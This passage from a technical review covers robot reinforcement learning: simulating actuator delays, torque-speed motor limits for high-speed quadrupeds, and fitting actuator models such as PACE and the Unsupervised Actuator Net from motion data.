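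In *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler method. Their "conservative agent" holds each observation until it is as old as the longest possible delay before using it. This makes the delay constant, so any method for fixed delays will work. The table compares the conservative agent with DCAC on two benchmarks, with delays drawn uniformly between one step and a maximum.

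| Task (score without delay) | Method | Up to 5 steps | Up to 10 steps | Up to 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (8,608) | DCAC | 2,562 | 1,825 | 861 |
| HalfCheetah (8,608) | Conservative agent | 5,584 | 4,810 | 3,727 |
| Walker2d (3,306) | DCAC | 2,079 | 1,492 | −3 |
| Walker2d (3,306) | Conservative agent | 2,843 | 2,122 | 1,026 |

Waiting doesn't explain the whole advantage, because the conservative agent also uses a newer learning algorithm designed to limit the problem of growing histories. But because it waits, the agent scores about the same as it would if every delay were the maximum, even when most observations arrive much sooner. On HalfCheetah, raising the maximum from 5 to 20 steps lowered its score by a third.

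### Delay buffers in robot training

For legged robots, researchers mostly keep a standard algorithm such as PPO and add the delay to the simulator, usually with a first-in, first-out buffer. At each physics step, the newest command enters the buffer and the actuator receives the oldest. With 5 ms steps and a lag of three steps, every command takes effect 15 ms late.

*MorFiC* (2026), on controlling quadrupeds of different shapes, randomizes the lag up to six steps, which is 30 ms if they are the simulator's 5 ms physics steps. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) uses a lag of zero to two simulation steps for the small biped Bolt. The team considers actuator delay and joint friction the two essential parts of its randomization.

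The simulator can draw a new delay for each episode or at every step. Drawing it per episode suits a delay that is steady but not precisely known. If the policy receives a history of observations and commands, it can compare its commands with the robot's response and infer the delay. Drawing it at every step represents jitter, but a careless implementation can deliver observations out of order. If the delay is one step at step 10 and four steps at step 11, the policy receives the observation from step 9 and then the one from step 7. Ramstedt and colleagues avoid this by keeping the newest observation received so far, so its age can grow by only one step at a time. In the conservative agent study, using observations out of order reduced performance and made learning less stable, especially when the delays varied widely.

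A real delay is rarely a whole number of steps, so for sensor readings *QuadKAN* (2025) interpolates between two stored states, as the Minitaur simulator did. Interpolation is less suitable for commands, because the midpoint between full forward and full reverse torque is zero torque, which the policy never requested.

Another way to add delay is to split the physics step. *Efficiently Learning Robust Torque-based Locomotion Through Reinforcement with Model-Based Supervision* (2026) pauses the simulation partway through a step and gives the state at that point to the model-based controller underneath the policy. The simulation then finishes the step with the old torque before applying the controller's new torque.

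Sensors and motors often need separate delays. *No More Blind Spots* (2025) trains a biped to cross difficult terrain using vision. It delays torque commands by up to 3 ms and the terrain map by up to 100 ms.

### Cameras and joints with different delays

*Vision-Guided Quadrupedal Locomotion in the Wild with Multi-Modal Delay Randomization* (Imai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied this mismatch on Unitree's A1 quadruped. The joint sensors updated every 2.5 ms and the depth camera every 33 ms. Running the policy network took 4 ms with joint and body readings alone, but 40 ms with camera images, which is a full control step at 25 Hz.

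For joint and body readings, their simulator draws a delay of 0 to 40 ms for each episode and interpolates. For vision, it stores the last 16 depth images, divides them into four consecutive groups of four, and picks one image at random from each group. The policy therefore always receives four images in order, but their ages vary, and the newest can be up to three control steps (120 ms) old.

The team tested the policies in simulation with moving obstacles and random delays of 40 to 120 ms.

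| Delay in training | Average distance | Time steps in collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 402 |
| Fixed | 9.9 | 546 |
| Random, with interpolated images | 7.1 | 95 |
| Random, with whole images | 11.4 | 84 |

The policy trained with a fixed delay travelled almost as far as the best policy but spent over six times as long in collision. Interpolating the images also worked less well, perhaps because a blend of two depth images can show the same obstacle in two places.

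In tests on the real A1 among sparse or moving boxes, the randomized policy travelled about twice as far as the policy trained without delay. In a forest, it travelled 35% farther. Collision counts were almost the same. The randomized policy also received images from a longer period, but a policy that received images from the same period without random delays did worse than both. The real-world tests didn't include the fixed-delay policy, and they don't separate the effect of delayed images from that of delayed joint readings.

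### The same delay with two gaits

How much an unexpected delay matters also depends on how the robot moves. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained two policies for Unitree's Go2 quadruped without any delay. One had a penalty on mechanical power and learned a trot that always kept at least one foot on the ground. The other had no such penalty and learned to bound, with all four feet in the air 22 to 26% of the time.

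They then delayed the commands in simulation by 20 ms, which is one step at the policies' 50 Hz.

| Policy | Velocity error without delay | Velocity error with 20 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding, no energy penalty | 0.17 m/s | 0.47 m/s |
| Trotting, with energy penalty | 0.19 m/s | 0.26 m/s |

Without delay, the bounding policy was slightly more accurate, but delay almost tripled its error. In one rough-terrain run, the robot tipped over after about five seconds. A robot in the air can't correct its course until it lands, so a late command can spoil the landing. The energy penalty favoured a gait that was more tolerant of timing errors, although it wasn't meant to protect against delay.

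Results on the real robot were similar. Both policies crossed flat ground in all five attempts. On the hardest obstacle course, the trotting policy succeeded four times out of five and the bounding policy never did. Kordos and colleagues think sensitivity to timing is a likely reason. The bounding policy also exceeded the robot's operating limits far more often on the obstacle courses, so delay may not have been the only cause. They didn't retrain it with delay, so it's unclear whether the gait itself was unsuitable or the policy had just never been trained to handle late commands.

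### Choosing the delay range

A fixed, measured delay should be enough when the delay varies little compared with a policy step, which is roughly Liotet's condition for treating a delay as constant. Wired robots that run the policy on board often meet this condition. On the humanoid in *Booster Gym* (2025), the round trip took 9 to 12 ms, a variation of 3 ms, which is much less than the 20 ms step of a 50 Hz policy. The team still trained with delays of 0 to 20 ms.

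Training with a range of delays is necessary when the delay depends on a wireless link, a camera or a busy processor, or when one policy has to run on several robots. It also protects against errors in measuring the delay. Imai and colleagues' fixed-delay policy shows the danger of training for only one value when the real delay varies.

Training on too wide a range of delays makes the policy too cautious. In the earlier joint example, a 10 ms delay just allowed a stiffness of 160, while a 35 ms delay required a stiffness closer to 40. A policy trained on delays from 0 to 35 ms that can't tell which delay it has must react gently enough for the longest one, even on a robot whose delay is always 10 ms. The conservative agent is an extreme case, and its scores fall because it always acts as if the delay were at its maximum.

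The evidence therefore supports training on a range of delays centred on the measured delay and only somewhat wider than its real variation. The range doesn't have to cover every rare case, since the Laikago policy trained with delays of 0 to 20 ms could handle 32 ms. Including zero is harder to justify if the robot's delay is never close to zero.

### A long delay on a cheap robot

*Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus, 2026) describes training for the Mini Pupper 2, a robot that costs about $300 and uses $8 servos that report only their position. Commands took 76 ms to produce movement, a very long delay, and the team trained with a narrow range around it, from 33 to 43 physics steps (66 to 86 ms).

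This is up to five policy steps at the simulated policy's 50 Hz, so full augmentation would require the last five commands, but the policies received only the last one. The team compared four types of network, and only the LSTM, which has its own memory, learned a stable gait under the standard training conditions. An ordinary feedforward network needed a curriculum that gradually increased the delay and other difficulties. Two other networks with access to past inputs, a GRU and a Transformer, failed within the training budget. Weddington and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's memory is particularly good at retaining old commands. A feedforward network with all five commands would have been a useful comparison, because it might have learned without the curriculum.

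They also report that the LSTM's gait withstands an extra 320 ms of delay. They tested this by giving the network simulated observations with the joint readings delayed further and checking whether its commands kept their rhythm, not by having the robot walk. The commands apparently had no influence on later observations. On the real robot, only 6 of the policy's 60 inputs came from sensors, which measured the body's tilt and rotation. A model of the servos supplied the joint positions, because the velocities calculated from real readings were too noisy. The robot walked in every commanded direction, so the gait clearly needs little joint feedback, but this doesn't show whether the robot could balance using joint readings that are 400 ms old.

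### Why delay can't stand in for bandwidth

The Mini Pupper's servos were also slow to follow commands, and their tracking got worse above 3 Hz. The LSTM's gait ran at 5.3 Hz in simulation. On the robot, the team issued commands at 25 Hz instead of 50 Hz, and the gait slowed to 2.8 Hz, just within the servos' range.

The simulator had allowed the faster gait because its joints responded after a delay but then followed commands quickly. Their stiffness of 70, damping of 1.2 and motor inertia of 0.005 give a natural frequency of about 19 Hz. Ignoring friction, the leg's own inertia and the torque limit, such a joint reproduces about 93% of the amplitude of a 5.3 Hz movement. The simulated model's predictions of real joint positions were off by 0.1 to 1.8 radians. Small networks trained on 390 samples per joint reduced the error to between 0.003 and 0.03 radians, at least for the recorded gait.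 Limited bandwidth probably accounts for only part of this difference, because the servos also behaved differently from one another.

The next table compares a pure delay of 53 ms with a simple lag that has a time constant of 53 ms and therefore a bandwidth of 3 Hz. The angle is how far the output falls behind the command, where 360 degrees is a full cycle.

| Command frequency | Pure delay: size, angle | Simple lag: size, angle |
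|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Hz | 100%, 10° | 99%, 9° |
| 3 Hz | 100%, 57° | 71%, 45° |
| 12.5 Hz | 100%, 239° | 23%, 77° |

The lag and the delay affect slow commands almost identically, so a test with slow movements can't show the difference. At 12.5 Hz, the fastest alternation possible for a 25 Hz policy, the lag removes more than three quarters of the movement and the delay removes none. A policy trained with delay alone can therefore still learn to rely on rapid full-force switching, as long as it sends each command early enough. Lengthening the simulated delay doesn't help, because the commands arrive later but are no weaker.

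A better model puts a low-pass filter after the delay buffer, with the bandwidth measured separately. An actuator network trained on suitable recordings can also learn both effects. Even with a buffer and a filter, the simulated motor can still produce full torque at any joint speed, which no real motor can do.

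## From 2022: motor limits in training for high speed

A robot's description file usually gives each joint a maximum torque and a maximum speed. A simulator that treats these as separate constants lets the joint produce full torque at full speed. A real motor can't do this because its back-EMF uses up more of the supply voltage as it spins faster. The torque-speed envelope is the set of torque and speed pairs that a motor can reach at a given supply voltage.

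Running robots reach the edge of this envelope, though walking robots may never do so. In 2022, the fastest reported speed for a quadruped trained with reinforcement learning was 5 m/s. Three later robots exceeded that speed after their teams added the envelope to the training simulator.

### Where a constant limit goes wrong

Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, fitted an envelope to the knee of Boston Dynamics' Spot. In one direction, the joint can produce 97 N·m at speeds of up to 9.48 rad/s. Above that, the limit falls in a straight line and reaches zero at 25.03 rad/s:

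torque limit = 97 · (25.03 − ω) / (25.03 − 9.48)

| Joint speed ω | Constant limit | Envelope | Torque wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rad/s | 97 N·m | 97 N·m | None |
| 12 rad/s | 97 N·m | 81 N·m | 16 N·m |
| 15 rad/s | 97 N·m | 63 N·m | 34 N·m |
| 20 rad/s | 97 N·m | 31 N·m | 66 N·m |
| 25 rad/s | 97 N·m | 0 N·m | 97 N·m |

On a graph of torque against speed, the constant limits form a rectangle. They wrongly allow a triangle with corners at 9.48 rad/s and 97 N·m, 25.03 rad/s and 97 N·m, and 25.03 rad/s and zero torque. This triangle covers 31% of the rectangle and includes the points of highest power. At the rectangle's top right corner, the simulated motor would deliver 2.4 kW, while the real motor peaks at just under 1 kW. A reward for running fast therefore pushes the policy towards the impossible region.

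The sloping edge also moves with the supply voltage, so a low battery mostly affects fast movements. If the voltage drops by 10%, the top speed and the speed at which the slope begins both fall by 2.5 rad/s. The available torque at 15 rad/s then drops by 25%, from 63 to 47 N·m, while the available torque at 5 rad/s does not change.

During braking, the back-EMF helps to drive the current. In the simple motor model, a joint moving at 20 rad/s can therefore still brake with full torque, although it can accelerate with only a third of that. At high speed, the two extremes of a bang-bang command no longer produce equal torque.

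### Clipping the torque during training

Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained Hound, a 45 kg quadruped built at the Korean university KAIST. The policy chose target joint angles 100 times a second, and a PD controller turned them into torques. Before applying these torques, the simulator checked them against each motor's limits:

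−V ≤ (R/K) · torque + K · ω ≤ V

V is the battery voltage, and R and K are the motor's resistance and constant, as in the Minitaur model. The torque also had to stay below a fixed peak. If a command broke either limit, the simulator cut the torque to the nearest value the motor could produce at that speed. The constants come from the motor's specification sheet, so the method needs no recordings from the robot.

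The check has to use motor speeds, because on Hound these differ from joint speeds by more than a gear ratio. The hip and knee motors sit in one unit with connected gears, so the knee motor's speed is

gear ratio × knee speed + hip speed

The maximum torque at the knee therefore depends partly on how fast the hip is moving. A fixed limit on the knee joint can't represent this.

Clipping also discouraged the policy from commanding torque the motors could not produce. Commands outside the motor envelope require more extreme target angles, and the reward penalised abrupt changes in the targets. With clipping, these commands incurred the penalty without producing any extra torque. As the target speed rose during training, the share of commands outside the envelope settled at a fairly low level with clipping and climbed much higher without it. The smoothness penalty was still necessary, because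 a policy trained without it made the real robot vibrate.

The team then tested Hound on a treadmill, raising the speed in steps of 0.5 m/s. A speed counted if the robot could hold it for ten seconds.

| Version | Fastest speed on the robot |
|---|---|
| Full method | 6.5 m/s |
| Without the reward for a symmetrical gait | 6.0 m/s |
| With the original, heavier foot | 5.5 m/s |
| Without the envelope in training | 4.5 m/s |

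Leaving out the envelope reduced speed more than either of the other changes did. The policy trained without it also reached 6.5 m/s in simulation, but on the robot it fell at 5 m/s. This is the clearest hardware evidence that the envelope matters. Shin and colleagues don't say how many policies they trained for each row, so small differences could be due to chance, but a gap of 2 m/s probably isn't.

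To find the speed at which the error begins, they also applied the envelope to the unconstrained policy in simulation. Below 3 m/s nothing changed, because the policy's commands were already within the motors' limits. From 4 m/s upwards its reward fell, and it fell further at higher speeds. At those speeds, the policy had been exploiting the simulator by getting part of its reward from torque that the motors could not produce.

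The constrained policy also worked outdoors. Hound ran 100 metres on an athletics track in 19.87 seconds and completed all nine attempts without falling.

### Fitting the envelope on Spot

Spot's knees use a screw mechanism, so their torque limit depends on the joint's angle as well as its speed. Miller and colleagues took the angle-dependent limit from Boston Dynamics' documentation. They had no specification for the speed-dependent limit, so they estimated it from the robot's behaviour. The simulator applied whichever limit was lower. The hips kept constant limits.

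Their first policy reached 3.8 m/s on the robot. The joints produced less torque than expected, overshot their target positions and swung the legs forward too slowly. The team recorded the robot following four sequences of speed commands, five times each, and searched for simulator settings that reproduced the recordings. They adjusted eight numbers, two for friction and six for the envelope's maximum torque, maximum speed and corner speed in each direction.

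The search algorithm, CMA-ES, tries a group of candidate settings, scores them and draws the next group from around the best ones. It ran for 100 rounds with ten candidates in each. The score compared the distributions of joint positions, joint speeds and policy outputs in simulation with those on the robot. Comparing two runs moment by moment would have worked badly because small errors add up and make the runs drift apart.

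After retraining in the fitted simulator, Spot ran at 5.2 m/s, more than three times the 1.6 m/s of its standard controller. It could also run with a gait in which all four feet leave the ground at once, which had failed on the robot before. These gains can't all be attributed to the envelope, because the team fitted friction at the same time and made small changes to the reward.

One mismatch remained at 4 m/s, where the knees struggled to produce enough torque to bring the legs forward and the swing was slower than in simulation. Miller and colleagues attribute this to unmodelled limits on how the robot distributes power. Giving each joint its own envelope treats the motors as if they had separate power supplies, but they share a battery. If all four of Spot's knees reached their peak at once, they would need 3.9 kW of mechanical power. If the battery can't keep its voltage up under such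 a load, every motor's envelope shrinks at the same time.

A simulator could model the voltage drop by adding up the motors' demand at each step and lowering the voltage to match. Randomizing the battery voltage, as the Minitaur team did, is a simpler approximation, but it doesn't tie the drop to the moments of highest demand. Braking creates the opposite problem, because the motors return current to the battery. Shin's team charged Hound's motor battery to 81 V instead of the full 84 V to leave room for that current.

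### A second voltage at very high speed

The quadruped BlackPanther2 weighs 36.5 kg and runs about twice as fast as Hound. In *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that the simple motor equation overestimates what the motors can do at such speeds.

The equation treats a robot's motor as a DC motor with a single voltage. Most of these motors are actually brushless, with three windings, and their controllers work with two voltage components that rotate with the motor. The q-axis component drives the current that produces torque. The d-axis component lies along the field of the magnets. The controller keeps the d-axis current at zero, and simple models therefore assume that the d-axis voltage is zero too. But in a spinning motor, the q-axis current induces a voltage on the d-axis:

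v_d = −N · ω · L · i

v_q = R · i + N · ω · ψ

N is the number of pairs of magnetic poles, L the inductance, i the q-axis current and ψ the magnets' flux. The two voltages combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, and the result must stay within what the supply can provide:

v_d² + v_q² ≤ (0.95 · V_bus / √3)²

The factor 0.95 is a safety margin. With BlackPanther2's 60 V supply, the limit is 32.9 V.

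An illustrative motor with N = 10, ψ = 0.01 Wb, L = 0.1 mH and R = 0.1 ohm needs 80 A for full torque. With v_q alone, the condition is 8 + 0.1 · ω ≤ 32.9, which allows full torque up to 249 rad/s. At that speed, however, v_d is 19.9 V and the combined voltage is 38.5 V, well over the 32.9 V limit. The full condition gives 205 rad/s, where v_q is 28.5 V and v_d is 16.4 V. The simple model therefore overestimates the range of full torque by about a fifth.

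The second voltage, v_d, matters much less at moderate speeds because it grows with speed times current. At 100 rad/s and 40 A, v_q is 14 V and v_d is 4 V. Their combined magnitude is 14.6 V, so ignoring v_d makes almost no difference.

It also weakens braking. The example motor's no-load top speed is 329 rad/s, and the simple model allows full braking torque up to that speed. With both voltages, full braking torque is available only below 303 rad/s. *VRA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern, in which a fast joint brakes weakly at first and more strongly as it slows down.

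Tao and colleagues made a second correction, for the magnetic saturation that the Minitaur team had also modelled:

output = command · (1 − α · |command| / maximum)

They fitted α to measurements of torque and current, but don't give its value. If α were 0.2, a command for full torque would deliver 80% of full torque, and a command for half torque would deliver 45% of full torque. Shin's team instead compensated for saturation on the robot by sending the motors extra current.

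### Results on BlackPanther2

BlackPanther2 reached 13.2 m/s on a treadmill and 11.65 m/s outdoors on concrete, where it ran 100 metres in 11.67 seconds. Tao and colleagues call this a world record for quadruped robots. Unitree reports a similar speed for a humanoid (TechNode, *Unitree says its new humanoid reaches 12.66 m/s and jumps 2 meters*, 2026). Recordings from BlackPanther2's outdoor run show that the hip motors, especially in the hind legs, worked close to the edge of the modelled envelope. Their torques and speeds were similar to those in simulation.

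Besides using the actuator model, the team kept each speed command during training within 1 m/s of the robot's current speed, so that no command required an impossible acceleration. To separate the effects of these two new elements, they trained policies in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and tested them in another, MuJoCo. They did not run this comparison on the robot. The last column shows how much the body pitched and rolled, relative to the full method.

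| Motor limits in training | Speed commands | Top speed in MuJoCo | Pitch and roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Near current speed | 12.4 m/s | 1.00 |
| Simple DC model | Near current speed | 11.7 m/s | 1.07 |
| Constant limits | Near current speed | 11.0 m/s | 1.21 |
| Full model | Any speed | 11.0 m/s | 1.45 |
| Constant limits | Any speed | 9.4 m/s | 0.88 |

Replacing constant limits with a simple DC motor model added 0.7 m/s to the top speed, and the refinements added another 0.7 m/s. Removing either the whole envelope or the team's method of choosing commands lowered the top speed to 11.0 m/s.

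Tao and colleagues say only that the MuJoCo tests used realistic limits. If those limits came from their own full model, the tests favoured the policy that had trained with it. The table would then show how much worse a policy performs after training with the wrong limits, but not that the full model describes the real motors better than the simple one does. The outdoor recordings support the full model's accuracy, but the team didn't compare them with the simple model's predictions.

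Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit on hardware. They gave two motors sudden torque commands at different voltages and temperatures, and found that a two-axis limit identified the achievable torques more accurately than a straight-line envelope like Hound's. They had measured the straight line at 48 V and rescaled it to 24 and 36 V, which may have put it at a disadvantage. They also continuously corrected the two-axis limit using the measured voltage, so the second axis may not account for the whole difference.

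### From unreachable torque to pitching

According to Tao and colleagues, a policy trained without the envelope learns to exploit torque that the real motors can't reach. The hardware then clips its commands, so the legs lack power, and the body starts to pitch back and forth near top speed.

Suppose a policy learned in simulation to correct a forward pitch by applying 97 N·m at Spot's knee while the joint moves at 20 rad/s. The real joint delivers only 31 N·m at that speed, so the body keeps pitching. The policy may command more torque, but the motor is already at its limit. When the joint slows, the motor can deliver much more torque, and the larger command may push the body too far the other way. The feedback is too weak at one point in the stride and too strong at another, which can sustain an oscillation even without any delay.

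The pitch and roll figures only partly support this account. With commands near the current speed, constant limits increased pitch and roll motion by 21%. But the policy that combined constant limits with unrestricted commands had the steadiest body. It was also the slowest and tended to tip forwards when accelerating hard, so it may never have reached the speeds at which the oscillation appears.

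Hound's fall at 5 m/s is consistent with the account, though Shin and colleagues don't report whether the robot pitched before it fell. Zhang and colleagues provide evidence for the later steps. They tested a conventional method that is meant to keep joints within their position and speed limits but ignores voltage. Near those limits, it commanded torque that a motor could not deliver, and the measured torque differed from the command. On a wheeled quadruped standing on two legs, the same method caused strong oscillations and the task failed, while a version that respected the voltage limit succeeded. These commands came from a hand-designed method, so the experiment doesn't show how a policy learns to exploit missing limits.

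### Which robots need the envelope

Whether a robot reaches its motor limits depends on how fast its joints turn while producing high torque, not on how fast it travels. The envelope could be ignored for Hound below 3 m/s, but a robot with higher gear ratios, a lower battery voltage or a heavy payload might reach it at a lower speed. Even jumping in place can require high torque at high joint speed.

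Before changing anything, researchers can record each motor's torque and speed in simulation and compare the points with the envelope, as Shin's team did. If every point lies well inside, adding the envelope won't change how that policy performs. If some points lie outside, a simple DC motor model corrects most of the error, and toolkits such as Isaac Lab and mjlab already include one. The second voltage and magnetic saturation matter mainly for robots that combine very high motor speeds with high current.

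Tao and colleagues suggest extending the envelope with flux weakening, in which the controller adds a d-axis current that opposes the magnets' field. This lowers the back-EMF and allows higher speeds, but a simulator would then need a different limit.

For slower robots, heat is often the more important limit. In *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026) identify overheating as a key limit on how long a legged robot can walk, especially with a payload. They add a thermal model of the whole robot to training, because a motor can overheat even when it stays well inside its torque-speed envelope.

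## 2025 and 2026: fitting actuator models from ordinary motion data

A specification sheet can give a motor's voltage limits, but not the friction, damping and delay of the joint the motor drives. The 2019 actuator network learned these effects from measured joint torque, which many robots can't record. Motor current is a poor substitute in a highly geared joint. *NeuralActuator* (Dou, Onyemelukwe and colleagues, 2026) fitted torque as a multiple of current on a low-cost arm, and the multiple came out negative for two joints, as if more current produced less torque.

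Nearly all robots have joint encoders, so several teams now fit actuator models to motion instead. They send commands to the robot, record how its joints move, replay the commands in the simulator and adjust the simulated actuators until the simulated motion matches the recording. Some teams adjust a few physical constants, and others train a neural network.

Motion data alone can't determine the overall scale of a joint's inertia, stiffness and damping. For example, a joint with an inertia of 0.1 kg·m², a stiffness of 40 and a damping gain of 2 moves exactly like a joint with double all three values when nothing touches either one. The second joint uses twice the torque, however, so it would push twice as hard against the ground. Bjelonic and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by treating the PD gains as known. Attaching a known weight to the joint also resolves it, because gravity then supplies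 a known torque.

### PACE: twenty seconds of leg swinging

Bjelonic's team calls its method Precise Adaptation through Continuous Evolution (PACE). The researchers hold the robot's body still in the air and make every joint follow a chirp, a sine wave that gets steadily faster. On ANYmal they used about 20 seconds of data. They keep the feet off the ground because a standing leg also has to move the body, which makes the effective inertia at the joint 10 to 100 times larger and would hide the actuator's properties.

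For each joint, PACE fits four numbers:

- the inertia of the motor and gearbox, as felt at the joint
- viscous damping, which grows with speed
- constant friction, which always opposes the motion
- an offset in the measured angle.

All joints share one more number, the delay before a command takes effect. A robot with 12 joints therefore has 49 unknowns. Each joint moves according to

inertia · acceleration = Kp · (q_target − q + offset) − (Kd + damping) · v − friction · sign(v)

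where q_target is the delayed command and the PD controller's part of the torque can't exceed a limit.

The team finds the 49 numbers with CMA-ES, the evolutionary search that Miller and colleagues applied to Spot. It simulates 4,096 copies of the robot at once, each with different values, and replays the recorded commands on each. Each copy's score is the average squared difference between its joint angles and the real robot's. The search takes 10 to 24 hours per robot on a single graphics card.

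Bayesian optimization is an alternative when fewer simulations can be run. It uses all the scores so far to choose the next values to try. *Beyond Binary* (2026) used it to fit the joints of a dexterous robot hand, with sudden steps and slow ramps as well as chirps.

Bjelonic and colleagues tested a single hip drive from Tytan, a 52 kg quadruped built at ETH Zurich, to check whether the fitted values are physically correct. The fitted inertia was within 2% of the calculated value for the bare drive and within 15% with a weight attached. On the complete robot, however, the fitted inertia of a hip joint was 0.106 kg·m², about four times what the drive alone should have. The team attributes this partly to the robot's design files, which underestimate the inertia of the thigh. The fitted constants therefore also compensate for errors in other parts of the simulator.

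Because the PD law stays separate from the fitted constants, engineers can change the gains without collecting new data, which they can't do with a network that maps position errors directly to torque. The team fitted Tytan at a stiffness of 60 and a damping gain of 2, and the simulator still reproduced the robot's motion at 145 and 5.

### PACE and the actuator network on ANYmal

The team trained three policies for ANYmal with the same rewards and no dynamics randomization. One used no actuator model, one used ANYbotics' current actuator network, and one used PACE.

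| Actuator model | Match with real motion in the air | Walking at a commanded 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | Poor | Failed, and a crane caught the robot |
| ANYbotics network | Good, but with more scatter and an offset of about 5° | About 0.85 m/s |
| PACE | Best | About 0.85 m/s |

The test in the air probably favours PACE, because it used slow, unloaded swings like those in PACE's own data. On the ground, the two models did equally well. PACE needed no torque sensors and much less data to match the network, since even the 2019 network needed almost four minutes of recordings.

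The policy without a model probably failed because its simulator lacked the joints' own damping, which is about eight times the 0.6 N·m·s/rad that the controller supplied.

Bjelonic and colleagues report detailed results for ANYmal, Tytan and Minimal, a 4 kg quadruped that climbed 20 stairs in 46 seconds. They have also used PACE on at least ten other machines, including Sony's robot dog AIBO, the humanoid GR-1 and two robot hands. On a running track, ANYmal D covered 4.1 km on one battery charge and used 32% less energy per metre, relative to its weight, than an ANYmal C running an earlier policy trained with an actuator network. The robot and the reward had also changed, so the energy saving can't all be attributed to the actuator model.

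ANYmal's recordings went up to only 2 Hz, because faster swings would have disturbed the suspended robot. As with the Mini Pupper, a delay and a lag look the same in such slow movements. If the 7.5 ms delay that PACE fitted is really a lag, the simulator still gives the policy too much bandwidth, because the lag would weaken a 25 Hz alternation by 35%. The risk is smaller on Tytan, where the team measured the motor's torque bandwidth directly, at about 346 Hz.

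PACE also doesn't model the robot's power supply. When the team trained ANYmal to run, it reached about 4 m/s in simulation but only 3 m/s in reality, because the battery hit its 32 A limit.

### The Unsupervised Actuator Net

In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* (2025), Nolan Fey and colleagues trained a 60 kg B2 quadruped with a Unitree Z1 Pro arm on its back to throw, lift and pull. The arm's joints are harder to model because they use harmonic drives, compact gearboxes in which a flexible toothed ring turns inside a rigid one. These have nonlinear friction and hysteresis, so the torque depends on how the joint reached its current position as well as on the position itself.

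Their Unsupervised Actuator Net (UAN) keeps the ordinary simulated joint and adds a corrective torque to it. No sensor shows what the correction should be, so the team trains the network by reinforcement learning, as if it were a policy:

1. Put the simulated arm in a state recorded on the real arm.
2. Replay the torque commands that the real arm received.
3. Every 5 ms, give the network the last 100 ms of position and velocity errors, and add its output to the torque.
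4. Reward the network when the simulated joint stays close to the recorded position and the corrections change smoothly.

Each replay lasts 20 seconds, so a correction that helps at first but later makes the joint drift earns less reward. All the arm joints share one network, which processes one joint at a time. Sharing the network makes its training data more varied, since joints near the base carry more load than those near the gripper.

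The team applied square and sine waves to one joint at a time, for about 50 seconds per joint, and then random torques to all six joints together for about five minutes, roughly ten minutes in total. It did not record a working policy because the policy's movements would have covered too few situations.

To compare actuator models, the team trained throwing policies for the arm on a fixed base, so that a bad policy couldn't topple the quadruped.

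| Simulator used in training | Result on the real arm |
|---|---|
| Standard simulator | Unstable, never threw the ball |
| Randomized gains, friction and inertia | Unstable |
| Randomization, with a policy that estimates the physics as it moves | Unstable |
| Actuator network trained on torque estimated from current | Transferred less well than UAN |
| Fitted friction, damping and inertia | Transferred less well than UAN |
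| UAN | Longest throws, closest to simulation |

The network trained on current was fairly accurate over a five-second throw, but its simulated joint drifted away completely over five minutes. UAN stayed accurate in both cases, including on a throw that was not in its training data.

Fey and colleagues wanted to curb reward hacking, their term for simulator exploits. Many earlier controllers were rewarded for following a reference motion, which limited the problem. A reward for throwing a ball as far as possible does not impose that limit, so a controller can increase its reward by using torque that exists only in the simulator. With UAN, the robot used its whole body to throw a 100 g ball about 20 metres, slightly farther than in simulation. It also held up a 10-pound (4.5 kg) dumbbell, although simple arm movements could not lift even 5 pounds.

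The evidence that UAN reduced exploits is indirect. Real and simulated throws agreed better, but the team doesn't show which exploits disappeared. The team also limited torque at high speed and capped the arm's total power, because the arm otherwise went into a protective mode. Some problems were outside the actuator. During development, two of the real arm's links, which could not break in simulation, failed under the load, and the team had to reinforce the structure.

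### Recording a robot as it walks

PACE and UAN both need special recordings, but Jeremy Dao and Alan Fern, in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, use less than five minutes of data from a robot walking with its existing policy. Like Miller and colleagues, they compare distributions of readings rather than matching the real and simulated runs moment by moment. For each joint, they sort the real and simulated angles from smallest to largest and average the differences between the two lists. They do the same for joint velocities and policy commands.

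The method needs no motion capture, but it discards some timing information. If every simulated joint moved exactly like its real counterpart but 10 ms late, the sorted lists would be the same, so the method can detect a delay only through its effect on the gait.

They compared three corrections for a simulated Go2 quadruped, using a second, altered simulator in place of the real robot. The first changed fixed properties such as friction. The second used a small network to adjust the policy's target angles 50 times a second. The third used an equally small network to add torque 1,000 times a second, and it produced the best policy. On a real robot, a torque correction of this kind substantially reduced drift, even when the robot walked on two legs.

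The corrected simulator is accurate mainly for movements like those in the recording. If retraining produces a very different gait, the team has to record that gait and fit the correction again.

### Fitting by gradient

CMA-ES is practical for fitting 49 numbers but not thousands of network weights. UAN avoids this limit by using reinforcement learning, which Schneider and colleagues consider unnecessarily complicated when gradients are available. A differentiable simulator calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the motion, so an ordinary optimizer can adjust all the parameters at once.

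Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, tested this on a motor with a 210:1 gearbox from the ROKI-2 robot. They cut each recording into short segments and started every simulated segment from the measured state, so that errors couldn't build up during fitting. To test the fitted model, they simulated ten seconds at a time from only the first reading.

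| Actuator model | Average position error |
|---|---|
| Network trained on torque from a test stand | 14.20 mrad |
| Two PD gains and inertia | 8.73 mrad |
| Network fitted to motion | 7.54 mrad |
| Network that corrects the command, trained by reinforcement learning | 7.17 mrad |
| Best torque chosen separately for every time step | 2.86 mrad |

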